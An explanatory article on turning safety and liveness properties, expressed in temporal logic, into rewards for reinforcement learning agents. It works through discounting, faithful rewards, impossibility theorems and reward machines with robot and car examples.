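# Rewarding safety and liveness: how reward design shapes what reinforcement learning agents learn

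## The basic ideas of safety, liveness and reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes the rule that produces the rewards, and they are the agent's only information about its task.

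Designers often want an agent's behaviour as a whole to have a certain property. A safety property holds when something bad never happens. For example, a warehouse robot should never drive into a person. A liveness property holds when something good eventually happens or keeps happening. For example, a server should eventually answer every request, for as long as it runs. Reward design for safety and liveness covers how to turn such a property into a stream of numerical rewards, and whether an agent that collects the most reward has the property.

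### A patrol robot and its environment

Consider a robot that patrols the upper floor of a building. It must keep visiting two rooms and stay off the stairs. Two routes connect the rooms. The hall is safe and takes two steps. The landing takes one step but passes the top of the staircase, and the robot falls down the stairs with probability 0.01 on each crossing. If it falls, it cannot climb back up.

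The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a starting state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here the states are room 1, room 2, the hall and the bottom of the stairs. The robot starts in room 1, and P(room 1, landing, room 2) = 0.99 while P(room 1, landing, stairs) = 0.01. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know P and learns about it only by acting.

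A label is a yes-or-no fact about a state. For example, "one" is true in room 1, "two" in room 2, and "stairs" at the bottom of the staircase, while no label is true in the hall. Each run of the robot produces a trace, which is the sequence of states with their labels. Traces are infinite by convention, so a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind looks only at the current state, which isn't always enough. In the example, a robot that always turns the same way in the hall can't keep visiting both rooms. It has to either remember which room it came from or toss a coin, which would take it into both rooms again and again with probability 1. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) therefore lets policies depend on the whole history, because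 the best policy for a temporal property may need the history, while the best policy for discounted reward does not.

### Return, average reward and satisfaction probability

A policy and an MDP together fix how likely each run is, so any way of scoring runs gives the policy an expected score. Write r₀, r₁, r₂, … for the rewards of a run, π for the policy and E for the expected value under that policy. The two common ways of combining rewards into a return are

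discounted return = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ], with 0 < γ < 1

average reward = lim inf (as t → ∞) of (1/t) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁ ]

The discount factor γ keeps the infinite sum finite and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Average reward measures only the long-run rate of reward, regardless of when rewards come. The formula uses "lim inf" because a policy can make its running average oscillate for ever, and the lim inf is then the lowest level to which the average keeps returning. In a finite MDP this is a technicality, because some optimal policy always has an average that converges, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

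Beside these stands the number the designer cares about. For a property φ,

satisfaction probability = the probability that a run of π has a trace that meets φ

This number involves no rewards. A run either meets the property or does not, and nothing is gained by meeting it early.

Suppose the designer of the patrol robot gives it a reward of 1 each time it enters a room from outside and 0 otherwise. The property is that the robot is never on the stairs and visits both rooms infinitely often. Three policies score as follows.

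| Policy | Discounted return, γ = 0.9 | Discounted return, γ = 0.999 | Average reward | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate by the hall | 4.74 | 499.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alternate by the landing | 9.08 | 90.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in room 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The landing policy survives n crossings with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after a hundred crossings and approaches 0 as n grows, so the robot eventually falls with probability 1. With γ = 0.9, this policy still earns nearly twice the return of the hall policy, because most of the return comes from the first few dozen steps. The hall policy earns more once γ exceeds 0.99. The waiting robot never falls, but its satisfaction probability is also 0 because it never patrols.

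### Temporal formulas for familiar tasks

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact language for properties of traces. Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977, as Lamport recounts in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024). A formula starts from labels, combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and adds four operators that refer to time. At a given step of a trace:

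- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the following step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- ψ U φ ("until") holds if φ holds now or at some later step, and ψ holds at every step before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. F φ is an abbreviation for "true U φ", and G φ is an abbreviation for ¬F¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when its negation never does.

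Yang and colleagues illustrate the language with three standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, a cart moves left and right under a hinged pole to keep it balanced, and the task is G up. In Mountain-Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top, and the task is F goal. In Pendulum-Swing-Up, a motor must swing a hanging pendulum upright and hold it there. The task is F G up, which means that from some moment on the pendulum is always up, no matter how many swings failed before then.

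The order of the operators matters. G F up means that at every moment an upright moment still lies ahead, so the pendulum is up infinitely often. A pendulum that spins in circles for ever satisfies G F up and violates F G up. The patrol robot's task uses the repeating form:

G ¬stairs ∧ G F one ∧ G F two

All LTL formulas belong to a somewhat larger family, the omega-regular properties, which are those that a finite automaton can recognise on infinite traces.

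### Safety and liveness defined

The terms safety and liveness come from work on programs that run several processes at once. In 1967, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that an ordinary program gives a correct answer if it stops (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop, so Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, generalised partial correctness to safety and termination to liveness. In a worked example from the paper, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one.

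These definitions were informal. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave one for liveness and a slightly more general one for safety. In that paper, a property P is the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. We write αβ for a finite sequence α followed by an infinite sequence β.

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
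- P is a liveness property if for every finite α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

G ¬stairs passes the first test because any trace that violates it contains a step onto the stairs, and nothing afterwards can undo that step. G F two passes the second because, whatever the robot has done so far, it can still meet the property by visiting room 2 infinitely often.

Alpern and Schneider argue that the second definition is as broad as possible. If some finite sequence had no good continuation, that sequence would be a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be at least partly a safety property. They also considered narrower definitions but rejected them because they left out clear cases, such as "every request eventually receives service". They admit that neither definition can be proved right, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not exact notions.

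In these definitions, the continuation β can be any sequence, including one that the MDP's environment cannot produce. G F two is therefore still a liveness property even when a robot at the bottom of the stairs can never return to room 2. Someone with a map of the building would know at that point that the run has failed, but a learner that doesn't know P has only the labels so far, which don't rule out a continuation that satisfies the property.

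Most requirements of practical interest combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the set of all traces whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every trace in P and every trace outside P̄. Both P̄ and L contain P, and any trace in both must lie in P, so their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, every continuation of α is outside P̄ and therefore in L.

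Their own example is the "until" formula a U b, which splits into the safety property that a does not fail before b has happened and the liveness property F b. The patrol task splits into the safety property G ¬stairs and the liveness property G F one ∧ G F two. The split need not be unique. The construction in the proof gives the patrol task a different liveness property, "keep visiting both rooms for ever, or reach the stairs at some time", which also yields the original task when combined with G ¬stairs.

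A second theorem in the same paper shows that, if there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. This is a reason not to read too much into the word "liveness". For instance, G ¬stairs is the intersection of "never on the stairs, or in room 1 for ever from some time on" and the same statement with room 2. Each statement is a liveness property because any beginning can be continued with the robot staying in that room for ever. Their intersection is G ¬stairs because no trace can end in both rooms. The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that every trace meets.

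### Finer classes

Results about rewards and learning often hold for only some safety or liveness properties, so the literature uses narrower classes. Yang and colleagues single out the formulas whose truth is always known after a fixed number of steps. *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) defines three further classes by whether a trace still satisfies a property when steps are added to or removed from its start.

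| Class | Test for membership | Example | What a finite run can settle in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | For some number H, the first H steps decide every trace | a ∧ X a | Success and failure |
| Absolute liveness | Some trace meets the property, and a trace that does so still does after any finite addition at the front | F a | Success only |
| Stable | A trace that meets the property still does after the loss of any number of steps at the front | G a | Failure only |
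| Fairness | Both absolute liveness and stable | G F a | Neither |

Absolute liveness is stricter than liveness because it requires that a trace satisfying the property still satisfies it after any finite number of steps are added at the start. Kazemi and colleagues give the example a ∨ F b, which means "a holds at the first step, or b happens eventually". This is a liveness property because any finite beginning can still lead to b. It is not an absolute liveness property, because a trace that starts with a and never contains b no longer satisfies it once a step with neither a nor b is added at the start. Absolute liveness matters for reward design because average reward is a long-run rate, which also doesn't change when a finite number of steps are added at the start.

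"Stability" has more than one meaning, and "fairness" has even more. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses "stability" for F G a, "eventually always", a usage common in work on control. In Sistla's sense, a property is stable if every sequence that satisfies it still does after its beginning is removed, as with G a. Sistla's "fairness" covers every property that depends only on the distant future, so the pendulum's F G up is also a fairness property. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, uses the word for a relation between two properties: L is fair with respect to a safety property S if every finite sequence that respects S can be extended to satisfy both. Sistla's sense is the one that recurs in the work on rewards.

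### How "never" and "eventually" fail

"Never" is the negation of "eventually", so G ¬stairs fails exactly when F stairs holds. Sistla proves more generally that the traces violating a stable property, if there are any, form an absolute liveness property. Lamport observes that when a safety property fails, one can point to the place in the run where it happened. When a property such as "x eventually equals 3" fails, there is no such place, because only the entire infinite run shows that x never took that value.

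The patrol robot violates G ¬stairs at a specific step, when it is on the stairs, so an engineer can log the violation and a monitor can raise an alarm. Watching the robot for a finite time cannot show whether it satisfies G F two. A robot that has stayed out of room 2 for a thousand steps may go there next, and one that has visited a thousand times may never return. For F goal, observation can confirm success, since the car only has to reach the goal once, but it cannot prove that the car will never arrive.

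This difference matters for reward design because an agent receives rewards one step at a time. A designer can punish a fall by attaching a penalty to the step onto the stairs, but there is no step at which neglect of room 2 becomes final, and so none to penalize in the same way. The designer can instead reward visits to room 2, but the return then depends on how soon and how often they occur, which the property does not specify.

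A deadline removes the difficulty by changing the property. "Every request eventually receives a resource" is liveness, but Sistla gives a version with a limit of two steps,

G(request → (alloc ∨ X alloc ∨ X X alloc)),

and this is a safety property, since a request followed by three empty steps (its own and the next two) is a visible violation. The price is that the designer has to choose the number. A patrol robot with a limit of ten steps between visits violates its task if a closed door holds it up for eleven, even if it then patrols without fault for ever.

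### Faithful rewards

A reward is faithful to a property if every policy that maximises the return also maximises the satisfaction probability. The term comes from *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* uses the corresponding term "optimality-preserving", and its definition adds two conditions. The rule that turns the property into a reward must work for every MDP, and it may not use the transition probabilities, since the designer of a learning agent generally doesn't know them.

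The patrol robot shows why each part of the definition is needed. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for entering a room, and the return is the average reward. The highest possible return is 0.5, and a robot that alternates between the rooms through the hall earns it while satisfying the property with certainty. But a robot that keeps stepping out of room 1 into the hall and back also earns 0.5, and it never visits room 2. This second policy maximises the return with a satisfaction probability of 0. One such policy is enough to make the reward unfaithful, because both policies have the same return and a learning algorithm could learn either one.

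A reward with memory, given only when the robot enters the room it did not visit last, fixes this. On this floor plan, every policy that maximises the average reward now patrols both rooms for ever and never falls. Now suppose the building has a new wing with two more rooms, also labelled "one" and "two", that are a single safe step apart, and the robot can reach the wing only by crossing the landing once. A robot that takes the risk averages 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, against 0.5 for a robot that keeps to the hall. Every maximising policy therefore accepts a 1% chance of a fall, although a policy with no chance of one is available. Whether the rule is faithful thus depends on the building, and a designer who does not know the building cannot tell if it is.

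The definition also covers only policies with exactly the maximal return. A policy that falls slightly short may still have a much lower satisfaction probability. Some results cover even fewer policies. Kazemi and colleagues aim for a reward whose maximisers are correct among policies that choose actions using only the current states of the robot and a finite monitor. A faithful reward can also be hard to learn from. Hahn and colleagues list effectiveness as a separate requirement, meaning that ordinary learning algorithms find the best policy quickly and reliably. For example, a reward that arrives only at the end of a long run can be faithful but give the agent almost nothing to learn from along the way.

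## Why the highest return can miss the goal

A run as a whole either meets a property or violates it, but its return is a sum of rewards, and the expected return averages these sums, weighted by probability. A larger or earlier reward can therefore outweigh a lower chance of success, as it did when the patrol robot crossed the landing to reach the new wing. The same trade-off arises in the simplest liveness task, reaching a goal once.

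### A sure route and a shortcut

Suppose a robot must reach a charging station, so its task is F goal. It receives a reward of 1 when it first arrives and 0 at every other step. Two routes lead there. The sure route takes 100 steps and always works. The shortcut takes 5 steps, but 10% of the time the robot falls into a pit and stays there.

As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, a run that first reaches the target at step k earns γᵏ under this reward. Some definitions leave the first step undiscounted, which divides both routes' returns by γ but doesn't change which is larger. The two routes compare as follows.

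| Route | Satisfaction probability | Return, γ = 0.99 | Return, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure route, 100 steps | 1 | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 | 0.905 |
| Shortcut, 5 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.856 | 0.896 |

With γ = 0.99 the shortcut earns more than twice as much, so an agent that learns perfectly will gamble. The sure route wins only if γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.9γ⁵, which means γ⁹⁵ > 0.9, or γ above about 0.9989. In general, a sure route of n steps beats a shortcut of m steps with success probability p only if

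γ > p^(1/(n − m)).

The threshold rises to about 0.9999 if the sure route takes 1,000 steps, and to about 0.99999 if it takes 10,000. The robot would also take much riskier shortcuts. At γ = 0.99, it prefers a 5-step shortcut to a 100-step sure route if the shortcut works more than 38.5% of the time, because 0.99⁹⁵ ≈ 0.385.

Changing the size of the reward does not help, since that multiplies both returns by the same factor. A penalty for falling into the pit can help, but the right size depends on the building. If the penalty for a fall at step 5 is 6, the shortcut's return is 0.951 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.285 and the robot takes the sure route. But in a building whose only route takes 5 steps and works 80% of the time, the same penalty gives that route a return of 0.951 × (0.8 − 1.2) = −0.380. The robot then gets a higher return by never setting out, so its satisfaction probability is 0 when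 it could have been 0.8.

### Why discounting favours gambles

Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied this failure for robots near traps, such as staircases indoors and steep slopes outdoors. They compared a reward for reaching the goal with a penalty for every action taken before reaching it. Without discounting, the action penalty guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal if some plan is certain to reach it. With discounting, neither scheme guarantees this.

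Discounting changes which route the charging robot takes. Suppose each step before arrival carries a penalty of 1. Without discounting, a robot in the pit accumulates penalties forever, so any plan with a chance of falling has an infinite expected penalty. The robot therefore takes the sure route, which has a total penalty of 100. With γ = 0.99, the penalties for staying in the pit forever add up to only 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The expected penalty is now 63.4 for the sure route and 14.4 for the shortcut, so the robot again takes the risky shortcut. The guarantee for the undiscounted penalty needs its proviso because, if every plan carries some risk of the pit, every plan has an infinite expected penalty. A plan that works 99% of the time then scores no better than one that works 1% of the time.

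Koenig and Liu explain that the agent gambles because discounting is equivalent to giving it a convex exponential utility function, which makes it optimistic when outcomes are uncertain. In the example, the value γᵀ of arriving at time T falls steeply at first and then levels off. An even chance of arriving after 5 or 195 steps has the same average delay as a sure arrival after 100, but it is worth 0.546 instead of 0.366. Never arriving is worth 0, the value that γᵀ approaches as T grows. A robot that gives up a sure arrival after 100 steps can therefore lose at most 0.366, however important the goal is to the designer.

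The problem can arise even without random events. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) warns that in robotics discounting causes a "large and dangerous deviation" from the true cost, and discusses paths that contain a cycle. For example, a robot that circles forever at a cost of 1 per step has an infinite true cost, but its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is only 100. If the path to the goal starts with a step that costs 150, circling has the lower discounted cost.

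The same trade-off appears in training language models to reason, when the reward is 1 for a final answer that a checker accepts and 0 otherwise. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to favour short reasoning. If γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return has the highest possible success probability and, among the policies that share it, the shortest successful runs. If γ is too low, the policy with the highest return may have shorter runs but be less accurate. The smaller the difference in accuracy between two policies, the closer γ has to be to 1 for the more accurate but slower one to have the higher return. For example, a policy that is right 80% of the time after 500 steps has a higher return than one that is right 78% of the time after 100 steps only if γ exceeds about 0.99994.

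### Frequent success and certain success

When the agent must reach the goal again and again (G F goal), raising γ may not help. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two policies. A steady policy is certain to succeed at every tenth step. A fast policy either succeeds at every step or never succeeds, with a 50% chance of each. With a reward of 1 for each success, they score as follows.

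| Policy | Average reward | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |

The fast policy earns five times the average reward of the steady policy but meets the property half as often. Its discounted return is also at least five times as high for every discount factor γ. A policy that succeeded at every step would earn γ + γ² + γ³ + …, and the fast policy earns half of that. The steady policy earns γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + …, which is at most a tenth of the full sum, because each of its rewards is the last and smallest in a block of ten.

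The problem here is that the designer rewards every success. Hahn and colleagues note that the frequency of reward does not matter for such a property, since infinitely many successes satisfy it however far apart they are. A fast policy gets the higher average reward whenever its chance of success is above 10%, and against a policy that succeeds once in a thousand steps, the threshold is only 0.1%. The designer could reward only the first success, but then the robot would have no reason to return to the goal.

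### A theorem about every discounted reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that, for discounted returns, no reward avoids this problem in general, even if it is more sophisticated than the simple rewards in these examples. Their Theorem 1 uses the property F goal and a fixed environment with four states. For every reward function and every discount factor below 1, there are transition probabilities for which some return-maximising policy does not maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

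The four states are a start, a goal, a waiting room and a trap. At the start the agent has two actions.

- "Go" leads to the goal with probability p and to the trap otherwise.
- "Wait" leads to the waiting room. At each step there, a door to the goal opens with probability q, and the agent passes through it. Otherwise the agent stays.

Once the agent reaches the goal or the trap, it stays there. Going therefore satisfies F goal with probability p. Waiting satisfies it with probability 1 for any q above 0, but with probability 0 if q = 0.

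The proof takes any supposedly faithful reward, scaled to between 0 and 1 per step, and constructs probabilities for which it is not faithful.

1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. Going always reaches the goal and waiting never does, so the return of going must be higher by some amount d > 0. If it were not, waiting would maximise the return and the reward would already be unfaithful.
2. Choose a number of steps t so large that γᵗ/(1 − γ) ≤ d/2. Whatever happens after step t can then change the return by at most d/2.
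3. Lower p slightly below 1, and raise q above 0 but keep it so small that the door almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. Going still earns almost the same return as before, while the return of waiting has risen by little more than d/2. Going therefore still earns more, although waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1 and going does not.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 for each step at the goal and γ = 0.99. In step 1, going earns 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99 and waiting earns 0, so d = 99, and t = 70 is enough. With p = 0.99 and q = 0.0001, the door stays shut for 70 steps with probability 99.3%. Going earns 98.0, while waiting earns only 0.97 even though it is certain to succeed.

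The argument works because a small change in q changes the discounted return only slightly, while the probability that waiting satisfies the goal jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q is nonzero. Giving the reward a memory does not help, because the proof does not assume that memory is limited. Alur and colleagues point out that the proof covers rewards that depend on the whole history of the run.

Knowing which transitions are possible is not always enough to design a faithful reward. It would be enough in this environment, because a designer who knew that the door sometimes opens and that going sometimes fails could faithfully reward choosing "wait". But suppose the waiting room has two doors, one to the goal and one to the trap, and both open very rarely. The chance of success after waiting depends only on which door is likelier to open first. This hardly affects the discounted return, because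 nearly all of the return comes from the steps spent waiting. A reward fixed in advance cannot rank waiting correctly against going for every pair of door probabilities.

### The same result for safety

Alur and colleagues add that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety properties. For example, suppose a robot near a staircase earns 1 for every step before a fall and nothing afterwards. It can move to a room without stairs, with a 10% risk of falling on the way and no risk after that, or stay on the landing, where it falls with probability 0.0001 at each step. Moving satisfies G ¬stairs (the robot never falls) with probability 0.9, whereas a robot that stays eventually falls with probability 1.

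With γ = 0.99, moving earns about 90 and staying about 99, so the robot stays on the landing. The fall comes after 10,000 steps on average, and by then discounting has made the lost rewards almost worthless. Moving earns more only if γ exceeds about 0.9991, and that threshold approaches 1 as the risk per step approaches 0. The designer could instead raise the reward for entering the room, but the proof's argument still applies. If the landing carried no risk, staying would be the only right choice, so a faithful reward has to give it a strictly higher return. Staying then still earns more when the risk per step is small enough.

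### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

The theorem assumes that the designer chooses the reward and γ before knowing the transition probabilities, though the choice may depend on the states, actions and labels. Once the environment is fixed, a sufficient discount factor does exist for reachability. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, proved more generally that every finite MDP with given rewards has a Blackwell discount factor below 1, and that any policy that maximises the discounted return for a larger γ also maximises the average reward.

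Their argument compares simple policies, those that always choose the same action in the same state. A finite MDP has finitely many of them, and the return of each, as a function of γ, is a ratio of two polynomials. The returns of two such policies are therefore either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many values below 1. Above the largest of these crossing points, the order of the policies no longer changes. If the reward is 1 for each step at a goal that the agent never leaves, the average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal, so an optimal policy for any γ above the last crossing point maximises this probability. For G F goal with a reward per success, the theorem gives no such guarantee, because the policy with the highest average reward can fail to maximise the probability of satisfying G F goal.

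The Blackwell discount factor depends on the transition probabilities. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, work out the returns for the four-state environment with p = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for each step at the goal:

going: γ / (2(1 − γ))

waiting: qγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + qγ))

Waiting earns a higher return if and only if γ > 1/(1 + q). This threshold is about 0.9901 for q = 0.01 and about 0.9990 for q = 0.001. Since q can be any positive number, no γ below 1 is large enough for every environment. If q were known to be at least 0.001, γ = 0.9991 would be large enough for this choice.

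In larger environments the threshold can be far closer to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) bound it in terms of the number of states, the size of the rewards (taken as whole numbers) and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. They note that a bound requires such assumptions. The denominator measures how finely the probabilities are specified, and in the waiting room it could be 1/q. They also cite examples with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3). For 90 states this is about a billion, so γ would have to be within about a billionth of 1.

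Setting γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution makes learning take much more work. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, for some methods that learn without a model of the environment, the work grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies it by a million.

### Ways around the theorem

A deadline removes the obstacle. If the first H steps decide the property, the designer can wait until step H and then pay 1 for success and 0 for failure, as Jothimurugan and colleagues describe. Every success then comes with the same delay, so discounting multiplies the satisfaction probability of every policy by the same number. If episodes instead end as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, early success earns more again. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a bound for this case. For episodes of at most H steps, the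 return differs from the satisfaction probability by at most ξ if

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

This does not require knowing the transition probabilities. With H = 100 and ξ = 0.1, it gives γ ≥ 0.99895, slightly above the exact threshold for the sure route and the shortcut. It does not help with the waiting room, because no fixed H is long enough for every q.

The theorem also does not rule out changing the environment or the return. Some constructions add a random end to the run or use more than one discount factor, but in those that Alur and colleagues reviewed, the right setting still depends on the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* shows that, for all omega-regular properties, a reward with memory can be faithful without knowledge of those probabilities if average reward replaces the discounted return.

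An algorithm can also learn to reach a goal without any reward. Palasamudram and colleagues have the agent estimate the transition probabilities and use them to compute the policy most likely to reach the goal. In stage k, the method assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. This eventually becomes true, and the permitted error, which also halves at each stage, becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. With probability 1, every policy from some stage on is optimal. The agent cannot determine when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the smallest transition probability and the gap between policies, both of which are unknown.

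## Giving the reward a memory of what has happened

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, a number r(s, a, s′) that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If two runs reach the same state through different histories and then continue identically, they earn the same rewards from that point on, but a temporal property can accept one run and reject the other.

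### One visit to the petrol station

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a small example. A self-driving car must visit a petrol station exactly once, to save time and fuel. The environment has two states, the road and the station. On the road the car can either stay there or drive to the station, and from the station it always returns to the road. Nothing is random. If the label p marks a visit, the task is

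(¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p),

which means that there is no visit until the first one, and none from the next step on.

No Markov reward is faithful to this task when the return is the average reward. A successful car spends some time on the road, visits the station once and then stays on the road for ever. Its average reward is r(road, stay, road), because a finite number of other rewards does not affect a long-run average. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so if the successful car has the highest possible return, the failing car does too. The theorem of Alur and colleagues depended on unknown transition probabilities, but here no suitable reward exists even if the designer knows the environment completely.

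Discounting does not help either. For any Markov reward, some stationary policy maximises the expected discounted return, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. On the road, a car following such a policy either always stays and never visits the station, or has some fixed chance of leaving at each step and visits repeatedly. The satisfaction probability is 0 in both cases, while a car that remembers its visit can achieve 1.

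### What else Markov rewards cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies three types of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, each of which picks one fixed action in each state. A reward expresses such a task if all acceptable policies have the same return and all other policies have a lower one. The second type ranks policies, and the third ranks finite runs. For each type, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

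One of their tasks requires an agent to use different actions in two states. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does, and has actions 1 and 2 in each. Write V₁₂ for the return of a policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. Since the actions do not affect where the agent goes, every return is a sum of one part for each state, and so

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

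The acceptable policies, on the right, therefore cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid either. A reward that also depended on the previous action could penalise repeating that action in the first task and changing direction in the second.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markov reward exists and constructs one if it does. They ran it on 200 random tasks per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward. The algorithm requires the transition probabilities. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

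Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They examined three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Example | What a Markov reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| Several objectives | Be as safe as possible, and only then as fast as possible | Only a fixed weighted sum of the objectives |
| Aversion to risk | Prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0 | Only the original return, rescaled and shifted (proved for γ of at least 0.5) |
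| Modal | Always be able to return to the start | A different reward for each known environment, but usually none for all of them |

Memory helps with only some of these tasks. Whether a cautious agent should gamble can depend on what it has earned so far. If runs have a fixed length, a reward function with memory can add up the earnings and base a final reward on the total. Memory cannot make the reward function put safety strictly before speed, because under any finite weight a large enough gain in speed makes up for a small enough loss of safety. Memory also doesn't help with the modal task, which depends on what the agent could do, because it records only what the agent has done. LTL cannot express this task either, since its formulas describe only what happens in a run.

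The results depend on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward always exists if the designer only wants to make one given stationary, deterministic policy optimal. They ask for a correct ranking of policies because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments. The petrol station example is a stronger objection for temporal properties, because even a policy with the highest return can fail there.

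A later theorem by Bowling and colleagues gives exact conditions for a Markov reward to suffice. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the designer's preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are the standard conditions for ranking gambles by expected value, and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth says in effect that if the same step t comes before two possible futures A and B, the difference in value shrinks by the discount factor:

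V(t, then A) − V(t, then B) = γ · (V(A) − V(B)).

The petrol station violates this condition. Let A contain one visit and B none. Without t, A is better than B, but if t is itself a visit, B is better than A. No discount factor can make a positive difference negative.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a reward function with a finite memory. It consists of a finite set U of memory states, a starting state u₀, an update function and a reward function. After each step of the agent, the machine reads the labels, outputs a reward and moves to its next memory state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office. Two memory states are enough for this task:

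| Memory state | Label | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | coffee | 0 | Memory changes to "has coffee" |
| Has coffee | office | 1 | The run ends |
| Either | anything else | 0 | Memory stays the same |

Entering the office earns 1 or 0 depending on whether the robot has been to the coffee machine. The reward is Markov in the pair of position and memory state, though not in position alone. If the agent observes this pair, ordinary learning algorithms work without change. With two memory states, a floor with 100 squares becomes an environment with 200 states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that the basic design cannot represent a reward that varies at random, because each output is a fixed number.

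Because the designer knows the machine, the agent can also learn more from each step. If a robot without coffee walks into the office, the algorithm can work out what the same step would have earned with coffee and learn from that too. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these hypothetical steps counterfactual experiences.

A machine with three memory states can record whether the car has visited the petrol station never, once, or more than once. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 at every step while the count is one, and 0 otherwise. The count can only rise, so it eventually stops changing, and a run's average reward is 1 if the car visits exactly once and 0 otherwise. The expected average reward therefore equals the satisfaction probability in any environment.

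The reward machines in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* can read states and actions as well as labels, and the paper's positive theorem for average reward relies on this.

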